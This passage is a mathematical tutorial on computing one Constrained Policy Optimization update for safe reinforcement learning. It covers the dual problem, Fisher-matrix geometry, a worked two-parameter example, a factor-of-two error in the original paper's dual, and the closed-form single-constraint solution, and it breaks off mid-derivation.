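# Computing one constrained trust-region policy update: dual problem, Fisher products, line search and recovery

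## The problem that each update has to solve

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues designed it for tasks where pursuing reward alone could do damage. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the example of a robot arm learning to assemble a product in a factory, where some movements it might try would break the arm or injure people nearby. CPO raises the expected reward while keeping a separate expected cost under a limit that the user sets. It aims to respect that limit after every update, so that the behaviour stays acceptable during training as well as at the end.

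In each round of training, the robot acts for a while under its current policy, the program records the states, actions, rewards and costs, and an update uses these records to adjust the policy. Several approximations reduce the update to a small optimisation problem with a linear objective, a linear constraint and a quadratic constraint. The later stages of the update exist largely to catch the errors from these approximations.

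### Reward, cost and limit

Circle, one of the test tasks in the 2017 paper, contains every part of the problem. A point-shaped robot moves in a plane and earns reward for running round a circle of radius 15. It earns more at each step the faster it goes round and the closer it keeps to the circle. Only a strip through the middle of the circle, reaching 2.5 units to either side of the centre, counts as safe, and each step outside the strip incurs a cost of 1. No wall keeps the robot inside the strip, so it can run full laps, which earn plenty of reward but incur far too much cost.

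A *policy* π is the rule by which the robot acts. For each state s (nine numbers for the point robot) it gives a probability distribution over actions a (two numbers). A neural network computes the centre of that distribution, and the network's weights, together with the variances, make up the policy's parameters θ. The *expected return* of a policy is the average total reward over many runs, with later rewards counting for less:

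> J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. The *expected cost* J_C(π) is the same sum with costs in place of rewards, and the *cost limit* d is the largest value of J_C the user will accept. Achiam and colleagues set γ to 0.995 and the point robot's limit to 5. They applied that limit to a slightly stricter cost, which included a learned estimate of the chance of leaving the strip soon.

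A decision problem of this kind, with a reward to maximise and one or more expected costs that must stay within stated limits, is a *constrained Markov decision process*. A policy is *feasible* if it meets the limit, J_C(π) ≤ d. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed making this the standard way to formalise safe exploration. A known weakness is that the limit applies only to an average. Ignoring discounting, a limit of 5 allows a robot that spends five steps outside the strip in every run, but also one that behaves perfectly in nine runs and spends fifty steps outside in the tenth. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that an expected-cost limit treats rare severe costs like frequent mild ones. CPO has this weakness too, however carefully each update is computed.

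### Judging a new policy from the old policy's data

The update has to use data from the current policy π_k to compare policies that the robot has never run. It does this with the *advantage* A(s, a), which is how much more return the robot can expect from taking action a in state s and then following π_k than from following π_k in s as well. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the same difference for cost, so it is positive when an action has a higher expected cost than following π_k. In every state, both advantages average to zero when actions are drawn from π_k.

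An identity that Achiam and colleagues take from Kakade and Langford (2002) turns advantages into a comparison of whole policies:

> J(π) − J(π_k) = 1/(1−γ) · E[A(s, a)], with states and actions both from the new policy π

The factor 1/(1−γ) turns the per-step average over states back into a total. The average gives the state at step t the weight (1−γ)γᵗ, so that the weights sum to one. At γ = 0.995 the factor is 200.

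The identity is exact, but it requires the states that the new policy would visit. The program can correct for the new policy's actions by reweighting each recorded action by the ratio π(a|s)/π_k(a|s). There is no similarly easy correction for the states, so it uses the ones the current policy visited. This gives a *surrogate*, an estimate of the new policy's reward or cost from data gathered with the current policy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the predecessor of CPO, why this works when the two policies are close. Suppose the policies pick different actions with probability α at each step. The surrogate correctly values the first disagreement in a run. It is wrong only when a second disagreement follows in a state that the first one led to, which happens with probability of order α². The surrogate therefore has the same value and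 gradient as the true return at the current policy. A small enough step that improves one also improves the other, but this argument does not establish how small the step must be.

CPO settles the size of the step with a limit on the change in behaviour. Its measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The bar in D̄_KL below marks an average over the states that π_k visits. With a single cost, the update in the 2017 paper reads:

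> maximise E[A(s, a)] over policies π
>
> subject to J_C(π_k) + 1/(1−γ) · E[A_C(s, a)] ≤ d
>
> and D̄_KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ

All the states come from π_k and the actions from π. The policies that satisfy the last line form the *trust region*. Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution can exceed the cost limit, or lose reward, by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest average advantage (of cost or of reward) that the new policy has in any state. At their settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, this bound is roughly 5,600 times ε, which is far too loose to rely on.

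### From policies to parameter changes

For a neural network, this program still takes too much computation to solve directly. CPO therefore replaces each of its three lines with the simplest approximation that is accurate near the current parameters θ_k. The change in the parameters is x = θ − θ_k.

Take the reward first. At x = 0 the new policy equals the old one and the average advantage is zero, so a first-order expansion leaves only a slope times x. Let g be the gradient of expected reward,

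> g = 1/(1−γ) · E[A(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)]

with states and actions from π_k and the derivative at θ_k. The estimated gain in reward is then gᵀx. Read literally, the objective above lacks the factor 1/(1−γ), and its gradient is smaller than this g by that factor. Nothing hangs on the difference, because multiplying an objective by a positive constant does not move its maximum.

In the cost constraint the same factor matters a great deal. Let c = J_C(π_k) − d be the current expected cost minus its limit, negative when there is room to spare and positive when the policy already violates the limit. Expanding the surrogate cost to first order gives c + bᵀx ≤ 0, where

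> b = 1/(1−γ) · E[A_C(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)]

is the gradient of expected cost. Here c is a total over a run, so bᵀx has to be a total as well. Suppose a program averages the cost advantages per step and forgets the factor. At γ = 0.995 its b comes out 200 times too small, and it will conclude that a parameter change must be 200 times larger than it really need be to use up the remaining room. A policy with room to spare can then run straight past its limit, while a violating policy can look beyond repair when one ordinary step would have fixed it.

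The KL divergence needs a second-order expansion, since both of the lower terms vanish. The constant term is the divergence of π_k from itself, which is zero. The linear term is zero too. One way to see this is that the divergence is never negative, so x = 0 is a minimum and the slope there must be flat. The direct calculation gives the same answer and is worth having: up to sign, the slope in a given state is the average of ∇log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions, and

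> Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are. What remains is ½xᵀHx, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence at θ_k.

This H is the *Fisher matrix*, familiar from statistics. Shrestha (2023), in *Natural Gradient Methods*, goes through the derivation. The second derivative of the divergence is the average of −∇²log π, and by the chain rule

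> −∇²log π = (∇log π)(∇log π)ᵀ − ∇²π/π

The last term averages to zero for the same reason as before, the second derivative of a constant sum being zero, and so

> H = E[(∇log π)(∇log π)ᵀ]

H thus measures how strongly a parameter change alters the probabilities of the robot's actions. CPO bounds the divergence of the new policy from the old, D̄_KL(π‖π_k), whereas Schulman and colleagues bound it in the opposite direction. KL divergence is not symmetric, but Martens (2014) points out in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that the two directions share the same second-order term, so expanding either one gives the same H.

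For any direction v, vᵀHv is the average of (vᵀ∇log π)², which cannot be negative, so H is positive semidefinite. But vᵀHv can still be zero if moving the parameters along v changes no action probability, as with a weight that feeds a dead unit. The trust region would then be unbounded along v, and H would have no inverse. Achiam and colleagues assume that H is positive definite, meaning vᵀHv > 0 for every nonzero v. Matrices estimated from data are often not positive definite. In experiments on supervised learning, Shrestha found that the Fisher matrix from a finite batch was very likely to be rank-deficient, and added a multiple of the identity to it. This is called *damping*. If the multiple is large, it outweighs the curvature and leaves little more than ordinary gradient descent.

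Put together, the three expansions give the *update problem*:

> maximise gᵀx subject to bᵀx + c ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

It is convex, so any local optimum is global. The formulation is still in use. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which requires cost to fall at every update, uses the same three expansions, and *CSPO* (2026) restates CPO's problem in the same symbols, except that it writes a instead of b.

### An ellipsoid, a plane and a small example

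With a positive definite H, the steps that satisfy the KL bound fill an ellipsoid centred on the current policy. The ellipsoid is longest in the directions that affect behaviour least. The linearised cost limit allows only steps on one side of the plane bᵀx + c = 0. Computing the update means finding the point furthest along g in whatever part of the ellipsoid lies on that side.

Two parameters are enough to show everything, with the following data.

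| Symbol | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| H | diag(1, 4) | A given change in the second parameter produces four times the KL divergence of the same change in the first |
| g | (1, 2) | Adding 0.1 to the first parameter raises expected reward by 0.1; adding it to the second raises reward by 0.2 |
| b | (1, 0) | Adding 0.1 to the first parameter raises expected cost by 0.1; the second has no effect on cost |
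| δ | 0.01 | The largest average KL divergence that one update may cause |
| c | varies | Current expected cost minus the limit |

A simple policy has exactly this H. It draws a two-number action from a normal distribution with means θ₁ and θ₂ and standard deviations 1 and ½, whatever the state. Its KL divergence is exactly ½(x₁² + 4x₂²), whereas for neural networks the quadratic form is generally only an approximation. The 2015 and 2017 papers both used δ = 0.01 in their experiments, and OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a page of documentation for its Spinning Up code, lists that value as the default.

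The trust region here is an ellipse reaching √0.02 ≈ 0.141 either way along x₁ and half as far along x₂. The plane is the vertical line x₁ = −c, and steps to its left are allowed. If c is below −0.141, the line passes to the right of the ellipse and the cost limit rules out nothing. If c is above 0.141, the line passes to the left, no step inside the trust region brings the cost down to the limit, and the update problem is *infeasible*. Between these values the line cuts the ellipse. That includes the range from 0 to 0.141, where the current policy is infeasible while its update problem is feasible, because one step can still repair the violation. In general the plane reaches the ellipsoid when c² ≤ 2δs, with s = bᵀH⁻¹b, which is 1 in the example. (The appendix of the 2017 paper leaves the ½ out of the KL bound, so its version of this test has δ where 2δ stands here.)

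Without the cost constraint the problem is the one that Schulman and colleagues solved in 2015, in Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). On the surface of the ellipsoid, gᵀx is largest where the outward normal Hx points along g. The best step is therefore a positive multiple of H⁻¹g, and requiring ½xᵀHx = δ fixes the multiple:

> x = √(2δ/q) H⁻¹g, with q = gᵀH⁻¹g

The direction was already known as the natural policy gradient, but its users picked a fixed step size by hand. TRPO instead computes the step length from δ at every update, which made a large difference in simulated locomotion. Schulman and colleagues gave the fixed-size method the best step size from a sweep, but it still did well only on the two easier problems and never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward, while TRPO solved all the problems (results are averaged over five runs). For large networks, inverting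 H is impractical, so H⁻¹g has to be computed another way.

In the example H⁻¹g = (1, ½) and q = 2, so the unconstrained step is 0.1 × (1, ½) = (0.1, 0.05). This step reaches the KL limit exactly, and its predicted reward gain is 0.2. A step along the plain gradient (1, 2), scaled to the same KL divergence, has a predicted gain of only 0.171 because too much of that divergence comes from changing the sensitive second parameter. The unconstrained step also raises the expected cost by 0.1. With c = −0.12, the constraint line cuts off the tip of the ellipse, but the unconstrained step is still on the permitted side, so CPO would take the same step as TRPO. With c = −0.05, the unconstrained step would exceed the linearised cost limit by 0.05, and the best permitted step is elsewhere on the ellipse.

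## The dual problem and how its solution gives the step

In the running example with c = −0.05, the best permitted step is where the line x₁ = 0.05 crosses the upper edge of the ellipse, which a drawing can show. A neural network has far too many parameters to draw. For the point robot on Circle, Achiam and colleagues used a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, which has about 2,800 parameters with the usual bias terms. The network for their simulated humanoid had about 9,000. CPO therefore solves a different problem, the *dual*, which has one unknown for each cost limit and one for the KL bound. A short formula then converts the dual's solution into the step.

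### Replacing limits with prices

Lagrangian duality replaces each hard limit with a charge for exceeding it. Textbooks usually minimise, so take the negative of the predicted gain as the objective. With m cost limits, the update problem is

> minimise −gᵀx subject to Bᵀx + c ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Column i of B is the gradient of the i-th cost, and c is now a list of m numbers, each a current cost minus its limit. Choose a price νᵢ ≥ 0 for each cost limit and a price λ ≥ 0 for the KL bound, and add the charges to the objective. The result is the *Lagrangian*:

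> L(x, λ, ν) = −gᵀx + νᵀ(Bᵀx + c) + λ(½xᵀHx − δ)

Exceeding a limit raises L in proportion to the excess, and staying inside it lowers L. The *dual function* D(λ, ν) is the minimum of L over all x, without the limits and with the multipliers λ and ν held fixed.

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, need only one line to show why D is useful. Take any permitted step x. Both brackets in L are then zero or negative and the prices are not negative, so L(x, λ, ν) is at most −gᵀx. D is the minimum of L over all steps, so it is no larger than L at this one. Hence D ≤ −gᵀx, or

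> gᵀx ≤ −D(λ, ν) for every permitted step x and all prices λ, ν ≥ 0

Any choice of Lagrange multipliers therefore gives an upper bound on the reward gain that a permitted step can achieve. This is *weak duality*. The dual problem is to find the lowest such bound by maximising D over the multipliers.

For the update problem, D has an explicit formula. When λ is positive, L is a bowl-shaped quadratic in x, and its lowest point is where the gradient vanishes:

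> −g + Bν + λHx = 0, so x = H⁻¹(g − Bν)/λ

To substitute this back, write w for g − Bν. The terms linear in x come to −wᵀH⁻¹w/λ, and the quadratic term gives back half of that with the opposite sign. What remains is −wᵀH⁻¹w/(2λ) plus the constants νᵀc − λδ. Multiplying out wᵀH⁻¹w, with q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = BᵀH⁻¹g and S = BᵀH⁻¹B, gives

> D(λ, ν) = −(q − 2rᵀν + νᵀSν)/(2λ) + νᵀc − λδ

CPO maximises this function and substitutes the resulting multipliers λ\* and ν\* into the formula for x. Without cost limits, the function reduces to −q/(2λ) − λδ, which has its maximum at λ = √(q/(2δ)). Substituting this λ into the formula for x gives the TRPO step √(2δ/q) H⁻¹g.

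In the example q = 2, r = 1 and s = 1, so for c = −0.05 the ceiling is

> −D = (2 − 2ν + ν²)/(2λ) + 0.05ν + 0.01λ

The prices λ = 10 and ν = 0 give a ceiling of 0.2, the gain of the unconstrained step. Raising ν to ½ lowers the ceiling to 0.1875. The lowest ceiling is 0.1823, at λ ≈ 7.56 and ν ≈ 0.622 (with a single cost limit there is a closed formula for these prices). The corresponding step is

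> x = (1 − 0.622, ½)/7.56 ≈ (0.05, 0.0661)

The step raises the expected cost by 0.05 and uses the whole KL allowance. Its predicted gain is 0.05 + 2 × 0.0661, or about 0.1823. This equals the dual's upper bound on the gain of any permitted step, so the step is optimal. The same check works however the multipliers were computed.

### Why the ceiling is reached

In general, the lowest upper bound from the dual may exceed the best achievable gain. The difference is the *duality gap*, and if it is not zero, the optimal multipliers could produce a step that does not solve the original problem. For convex problems, *Slater's condition* guarantees that the gap is zero. It requires a point that satisfies every constraint strictly. In Boyd and Vandenberghe's refined version, linear constraints may hold with equality. For CPO, this version requires a step x with ½xᵀHx < δ and Bᵀx + c ≤ 0.

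A policy that meets all its cost limits always satisfies the condition, because the step x = 0 meets the limits and lies in the interior of the ellipsoid. In *LOCU*, which presents a method for updates with several cost limits, Lim and Yoo (2026) state the result for a policy strictly inside all of them. If the current policy violates a limit, the condition can still hold, provided that some step in the interior of the ellipsoid meets all the limits.

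One curve shows why a strictly feasible point is enough. Let a = −c be the amount by which an update may raise the expected cost in the example, and let v(a) be the best predicted gain under that allowance. If the step uses the whole allowance, x₁ = a, the KL bound leaves 4x₂² = 0.02 − a² for the second parameter, which contributes 2x₂ to the reward. Hence

> v(a) = a + √(0.02 − a²) for a between −0.141 and 0.1

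Beyond a = 0.1 the unconstrained step is permitted, and v stays at 0.2.

For a fixed multiplier ν, the best choice of λ gives a ceiling equal to the height, at the actual allowance a, of the lowest straight line of slope ν that never falls below the curve. Because the curve is concave, its tangent at a = 0.05 never falls below it and touches it at that point. The tangent's slope is 0.622, the value of ν found above, so there is no gap between the ceiling and the curve at a = 0.05. A curve with a dent there would have a gap, because any line above the whole curve would pass over the dent without touching the bottom.

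A concave curve can still have a vertical tangent, which is why the argument needs a strictly feasible point. At a = −0.141, the left end of the curve, the only permitted step is (−0.141, 0), which uses the whole KL allowance. The tangent there is vertical, and no finite multiplier gives that slope. The upper bound still falls toward the best gain as ν grows without bound, but D never attains its maximum, so there are no multipliers to put into the formula for x. If a strictly feasible point exists, the curve continues to the left of the point where we draw the tangent, and a vertical line there would cut through the region below the curve. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove the general result with the same geometric argument, using a plane in place of the tangent line.

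Still further left, the update problem is infeasible and D increases without bound, so CPO has to test feasibility before it tries to solve the dual.

It remains to show that the formula for x returns the solution itself. When there is no gap, the solution of the update problem must also minimise L at the best prices. If λ\* > 0 and H is positive definite, L has only one minimiser, namely

> x\* = H⁻¹(g − Bν\*)/λ\*

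The exception, λ\* = 0, can arise only if g is itself a combination of the cost gradients with nonnegative weights.

### What the prices mean

The slope of the curve also gives ν\* its meaning as the rate at which the best predicted gain rises as the cost limit loosens. In the example ν\* = 0.622, so loosening the limit by 0.01 should add about 0.0062 of reward. On the curve, the actual gain is 0.0058, and tightening the limit by the same amount loses 0.0066. In general, according to Boyd and Vandenberghe, the estimate from ν\* is never smaller than the benefit of loosening a limit and never larger than the loss from tightening it.

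The multiplier λ\* is the rate at which the optimal gain rises with the KL bound δ. In the example, λ\* is 7.56, so raising δ from 0.01 to 0.011 should add about 0.0076 to the gain. The actual increase is 0.0074. The multipliers for the KL bound and the cost limit affect each other. Without an active cost limit, λ\* is 10. With c = −0.05 it falls to 7.56, because the cost limit holds the first parameter in place and any extra divergence can come only from changing the second.

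If a constraint is slack at the solution, its multiplier ν\* is zero, a property called *complementary slackness*. At c = −0.12 the unconstrained step is permitted, so ν\* = 0. The multiplier rises as the allowance shrinks, and it passes 1 when the policy is exactly at its limit (c = 0). It is 2 at c = 0.1, where the best repairing step has a predicted gain of zero, and 8 at c = 0.14, just before the update problem becomes infeasible. A very large ν in a training log is therefore a sign that the policy is close to the point where one step can no longer repair the violation.

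The dual solution also relates CPO to the older practice of subtracting a penalty from the reward. The vector g − Bν\* is the gradient of a penalised reward, which is the reward minus ν\* times the cost. When the KL bound is active, CPO's step is exactly the TRPO step for this penalised reward. With ν\* = 0.622, one unit of expected cost counts as much in the update as 0.622 units of reward. With a fixed penalty, the user has to guess this coefficient beforehand, whereas CPO, as Achiam and colleagues put it, picks the penalty coefficients automatically.

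λ\* and ν\* measure how much the predicted gain in the approximated problem would change if the limits were loosened slightly, not how much the new policy's actual return would change. Their size also depends on how a program scales the reward gradient g. If g lacks the factor 1/(1−γ), both are smaller by that factor, but the step is the same.

### What kind of program it is

Papers often use "quadratic program" loosely here. *CSPO*, for instance, applies the term to CPO's update problem. Boyd and Vandenberghe define a quadratic program as minimising a convex quadratic function over a region with flat sides. The update problem has a linear objective and a region with one curved side, so it belongs to the wider class of *quadratically constrained* quadratic programs.

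The dual's only constraints, λ ≥ 0 and ν ≥ 0, are linear. For a fixed λ, D is a concave quadratic in ν, so maximising it is a quadratic program. But λ is also unknown, and the term wᵀH⁻¹w/λ is a quadratic divided by a linear function, so the full dual is not a quadratic program. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that such quotients are convex when the denominator is positive. This one enters D with a minus sign, so D is concave in λ and ν together and any local maximum is global. Achiam and colleagues accurately call the dual a convex program in m + 1 variables.

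One of those variables can go. Write ‖w‖ for √(wᵀH⁻¹w), the length of w in the H⁻¹ norm. For a fixed ν, the part of the ceiling that depends on λ is ‖w‖²/(2λ) + λδ. The first term falls and the second rises as λ grows, and the sum is smallest where the two are equal, at λ = ‖w‖/√(2δ). Each term is then √(2δ)·‖w‖/2, and the dual becomes

> minimise √(2δ)·‖g − Bν‖ − νᵀc over ν ≥ 0

The norm here is not squared, so this is not a quadratic program either. We can turn it into a *second-order cone program*, a standard class with its own solvers, by introducing a variable t with ‖g − Bν‖ ≤ t and minimising √(2δ)·t − νᵀc. A solver written only for quadratic programs cannot solve the whole dual at once, but it can solve the problem for one value of λ at a time.

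The dual is simpler when c = 0, meaning every cost is exactly at its limit. The term νᵀc disappears, and squaring the norm does not change where its minimum occurs, so the dual can be solved as an ordinary quadratic program. This program finds the combination of cost gradients, with nonnegative weights, that is closest to g, and the step follows the part of g that remains. In the example, ν = 1 removes the first component of g entirely, so all of the KL allowance goes into the second parameter and the step is (0, 0.0707).

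### Thousands of parameters, m + 1 directions

With one cost limit, the dual depends on the network only through q, r and s. It has two unknowns, or m + 1 with m limits, regardless of the network's size. For the humanoid, this replaces an optimisation over about 9,000 parameters, whose matrix H would have about 81 million entries. Computing H⁻¹g and the columns of H⁻¹B still requires solving m + 1 full-size linear systems. Lim and Yoo find that these systems account for most of the computation in an update and that solving the dual adds little.

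Computing the step requires only the same m + 1 vectors, because the formula for x places it in the span of H⁻¹g and the columns of H⁻¹B. Lim and Yoo prove this without using the dual, so their argument also covers cases in which optimal dual variables do not exist or λ\* is zero.

Take any permitted step x and split it into y + z. The part y lies in the span, and z satisfies uᵀHz = 0 for every vector u in the span. Such a split always exists when H is positive definite. The effect of z on the predicted reward is

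> gᵀz = (H⁻¹g)ᵀHz = 0

because H⁻¹g is in the span. The same calculation with bᵢ in place of g shows that z has no effect on any of the linearised costs. It does use up divergence, since the cross term vanishes and

> ½xᵀHx = ½yᵀHy + ½zᵀHz

Removing a nonzero z therefore lowers the KL divergence without changing the predicted reward or costs. Every permitted step has a permitted counterpart in the span with the same predicted reward, so the span contains a best step. In the two-parameter example the span is the whole plane, so this doesn't narrow the search, but in a network the span is a tiny part of the parameter space.

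The update problem therefore needs only m + 1 unknowns, and a program could solve it directly in those coordinates, as Lim and Yoo do. They choose basis vectors for the span that have unit length and are perpendicular to each other when H defines lengths and angles. In these coordinates the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius √(2δ), and each cost limit is still a flat boundary.

### A factor of two in the 2017 paper

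The dual in the 2017 paper does not match the paper's stated KL bound. Equation 11 has the bound ½xᵀHx ≤ δ, which leads to the term −λδ derived above, but equation 12, which gives the dual, has −λδ/2. The difference comes from the appendix, where Achiam and colleagues write the bound as xᵀHx ≤ δ and the multiplier as λ/2. For that bound, −λδ/2 is correct. Replacing δ by 2δ throughout the appendix's formulas makes them consistent with equation 11.

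Equation 12, used as written, makes the unconstrained step too short by a factor of √2. In the example, λ\* is 14.1 instead of 10, and the step is (0.071, 0.035) instead of (0.1, 0.05). The shorter step uses half the allowed divergence. When a cost limit is active, the direction also changes. At c = −0.05, the step becomes (0.05, 0.043). It still reaches the cost limit, but its predicted gain is 0.137, a quarter less than the correct 0.182.

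These errors make the update more cautious than the user intended. In the example, the appendix's feasibility test would trigger the recovery step when c exceeds 0.1 instead of 0.141. The paper's recovery step, however, contains √(2δ) and so follows the convention of equation 11. A program that copied each formula as printed would allow twice as much divergence in recovery as in a normal update.

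*Lagrangian Duality in Reinforcement Learning* (Pasula, 2020) has the opposite mismatch in its account of TRPO. It states the bound as xᵀHx ≤ δ but uses the step size √(2δ/q), which gives xᵀHx = 2δ before any line search shortens the step. Only the bound needs correcting, since the step is right for ½xᵀHx ≤ δ. The error in equation 12, by contrast, does change the step. Switching off the cost limits exposes it, because the step from the dual should then satisfy ½xᵀHx = δ, but equation 12 as printed gives ½xᵀHx = δ/2.

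## The closed-form solution for one cost constraint

With a single cost limit, the dual can be solved for its two unknowns, λ and ν, using ordinary calculus. Theorem 2 in the appendix of the CPO paper gives the solution. Each task in the paper's experiments had one cost limit, so Achiam and colleagues could use the theorem for every update without a numerical solver for the dual. The theorem assumes that a strictly feasible step exists.

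### The best ν for a given λ

For one limit, the dual function from the previous section is

> D(λ, ν) = −(q − 2rν + sν²)/(2λ) + νc − λδ

If λ is fixed, this is a parabola in ν that opens downwards. Its slope is (r − sν)/λ + c, so its top is at ν = (r + λc)/s. If that value is negative, D falls from ν = 0 onwards, and zero is the best price the dual allows. Therefore

> ν = max(0, (r + λc)/s)

The formula for ν can also be derived without calculus. At ν = 0 the step is H⁻¹g/λ, which changes the expected cost by r/λ and exceeds the limit by r/λ + c. Each unit of ν subtracts H⁻¹b/λ from the step, which lowers the cost by s/λ. Dividing the excess by this reduction gives ν = (r + λc)/s. If there is no excess, ν stays at zero.

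Substituting this ν into D leaves a function of λ alone, with one formula where r + λc is positive and another where it is not. Where r + λc > 0, the cost limit is active and

> D_a(λ) = −½[(q − r²/s)/λ + (2δ − c²/s)λ] + rc/s

Where r + λc ≤ 0, ν is zero and the cost terms disappear:

> D_b(λ) = −½[q/λ + 2δλ]

### Two candidates for λ

Both brackets have the form m/λ + nλ. For positive m and n, this sum equals (√(m/λ) − √(nλ))² + 2√(mn), so it is smallest where the square vanishes, at λ = √(m/n). Each branch therefore has its own candidate:

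> λ_a = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)) when the cost limit is active
>
> λ_b = √(q/(2δ)) when it is not

A candidate λ is valid only if it lies in the range where its branch applies. Suppose c < 0, so the policy is below its cost limit, and r > 0, so the unconstrained step would raise the cost. Then D_a applies for λ < −r/c and D_b applies for λ ≥ −r/c. If c < 0 and r ≤ 0, then r + λc is never positive, so D_b applies for every λ.

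Theorem 2 handles the ranges by moving each candidate to the nearest point of its own range and then choosing whichever gives the larger value of D. The move is essential. Subtracting one branch from the other gives

> D_a(λ) − D_b(λ) = (r + λc)²/(2sλ)

which is never negative. A program that compared the two peaks without moving them would choose λ_a every time the plane cuts the trust region, including when the cost limit has no effect on the solution. Outside its own range, D_a exceeds D_b only because it corresponds to a negative ν.

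### What the two differences measure

A geometric picture makes the formula for λ_a easier to remember. If we measure the squared length of a step x as xᵀHx, which is twice its predicted KL divergence, the trust region is again a ball of radius √(2δ).

The point of the plane bᵀx + c = 0 nearest to the current policy is

> x₀ = −(c/s)H⁻¹b

To verify this, write any other point of the plane as x₀ + z with bᵀz = 0. The cross term x₀ᵀHz equals −(c/s)bᵀz = 0, so the squared length is c²/s + zᵀHz, which is at least c²/s. The plane therefore cuts the trust region if 2δ − c²/s is positive and misses it if negative. When it cuts, the permitted points on the plane form a disc around x₀ with squared radius 2δ − c²/s.

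*CSPO* finds the nearest point in the same way but uses ordinary Euclidean length, so the distance to the plane is |c|/‖b‖. Measuring length with H instead can change which limits a step can reach. In the running example, the lines x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.1 are the same Euclidean distance from the origin. Under H, reaching x₁ = 0.1 takes a squared length of 0.01, which is within the allowance of 0.02, while reaching x₂ = 0.1 takes 0.04, twice the allowance.

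The other difference, q − r²/s, measures how much of the reward direction is left after removing its effect on cost. Let

> u = H⁻¹g − (r/s)H⁻¹b

Then bᵀu = r − r = 0, so moving along u leaves the linearised cost unchanged. The squared length of u is q − 2r²/s + r²/s = q − r²/s. A squared length cannot be negative, so r² ≤ qs, which is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the example, u = (0, ½) and q − r²/s = 1, which is half of q.

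Substituting ν = (r + λc)/s into the formula for the step now gives

> x = x₀ + u/λ_a

The step goes to the nearest point of the plane and then moves within the plane, in the direction that raises reward fastest, as far as the edge of the disc. Since λ_a is the length of u divided by the radius of the disc, dividing u by λ_a gives it exactly the right length. The predicted gain is

> gᵀx = −rc/s + √((q − r²/s)(2δ − c²/s))

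*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) solves the same problem with the identity matrix in place of H, so the trust region is a Euclidean ball in parameter space and s is ‖b‖².

### Signs in the paper's version

Theorem 2 minimises gᵀx, so its g is the gradient of a loss and equals minus the reward gradient used here. This reverses the sign of r but leaves q unchanged, because g appears twice in q. As before, the theorem's δ corresponds to 2δ here.

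| Quantity | Maximisation, ½xᵀHx ≤ δ | Theorem 2: minimisation, xᵀHx ≤ δ |
|---|---|---|
| g | gradient of reward | minus the gradient of reward |
| r = gᵀH⁻¹b | positive if the unconstrained step raises cost | negative if the unconstrained step raises cost |
| q, s, b, c, H | as defined | the same |
| Cost limit active when | r + λc > 0 | λc − r > 0 |
| ν | max(0, (r + λc)/s) | max(0, (λc − r)/s) |
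| λ, limit active | √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)) | √((q − r²/s)/(δ − c²/s)) |
| λ, limit inactive | √(q/(2δ)) | √(q/δ) |
| Constant in D_a | +rc/s | −rc/s |
| Step | H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ | −H⁻¹(g + νb)/λ |

λ has the same value in both columns because Achiam and colleagues attach λ/2 to their KL bound. For c < 0, they write the range of the active branch as [0, r/c), which assumes that their r is negative. If r is positive, the range is empty.

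The sign of r and the factor of two are independent choices, and other papers combine them differently. *Adaptive dynamic programming for nonaffine nonlinear optimal control problem with state constraints* (2019) minimises but keeps the ½, so its dual contains +2νᵀr and the full term −λδ. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) uses the same signs and factor as the maximisation column but swaps the names λ and ν. Dai and colleagues maximise and leave out the ½.

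Combining r from one column with a formula from the other can remove the cost limit, so it is worth checking software for this mistake. In the example with c = −0.05, r = 1 and λ = 7.56, the minimisation formula gives ν = max(0, −0.378 − 1) = 0. The step becomes (0.132, 0.066), which exceeds the cost limit by 0.082 and the KL bound by 75 per cent.

### A shorter rule

Theorem 2's projections and comparison are correct, but a program doesn't need them. If the update problem is feasible and g is neither zero nor parallel to b, the program can compute r√(2δ/q) + c, the linearised cost of the unconstrained step relative to the limit. If this value is zero or negative, the program takes the unconstrained step. Otherwise, it uses λ_a and ν = (r + λ_a c)/s.

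Half of the proof is immediate. The unconstrained step has the largest predicted gain in the trust region, so it is optimal if it meets the cost limit.

Suppose that the unconstrained step exceeds the cost limit and that the best permitted step x\* leaves some room, so bᵀx\* + c < 0. A short enough move from x\* straight towards the unconstrained step stays within the cost limit, and it stays inside the trust region because the region is convex. The move also increases the predicted gain, because the unconstrained step is the only point in the trust region where the gain is largest. This contradicts the assumption that x\* is the best permitted step, so x\* must lie on the plane bᵀx + c = 0.

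The last step is to find the best point on the plane. At x₀ + z the predicted gain is −rc/s + gᵀz, and gᵀz equals uᵀHz because bᵀz = 0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, uᵀHz is largest for a given length of z when z points along u. The best z therefore points along u and extends to the edge of the disc, which gives the active step x₀ + u/λ_a. This argument does not depend on the sign of c, so the rule also covers a policy that has exceeded its limit but can return in one step.

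Algebra shows why this agrees with Theorem 2. The unconstrained step exceeds the limit by (r + λ_b c)/λ_b, so checking its cost is the same as checking whether λ_b lies in its own range. For c < 0 and r > 0, the step exceeds the limit when 2δr² > qc². Subtracting r²c²/s from both sides gives

> r²(2δ − c²/s) > c²(q − r²/s)

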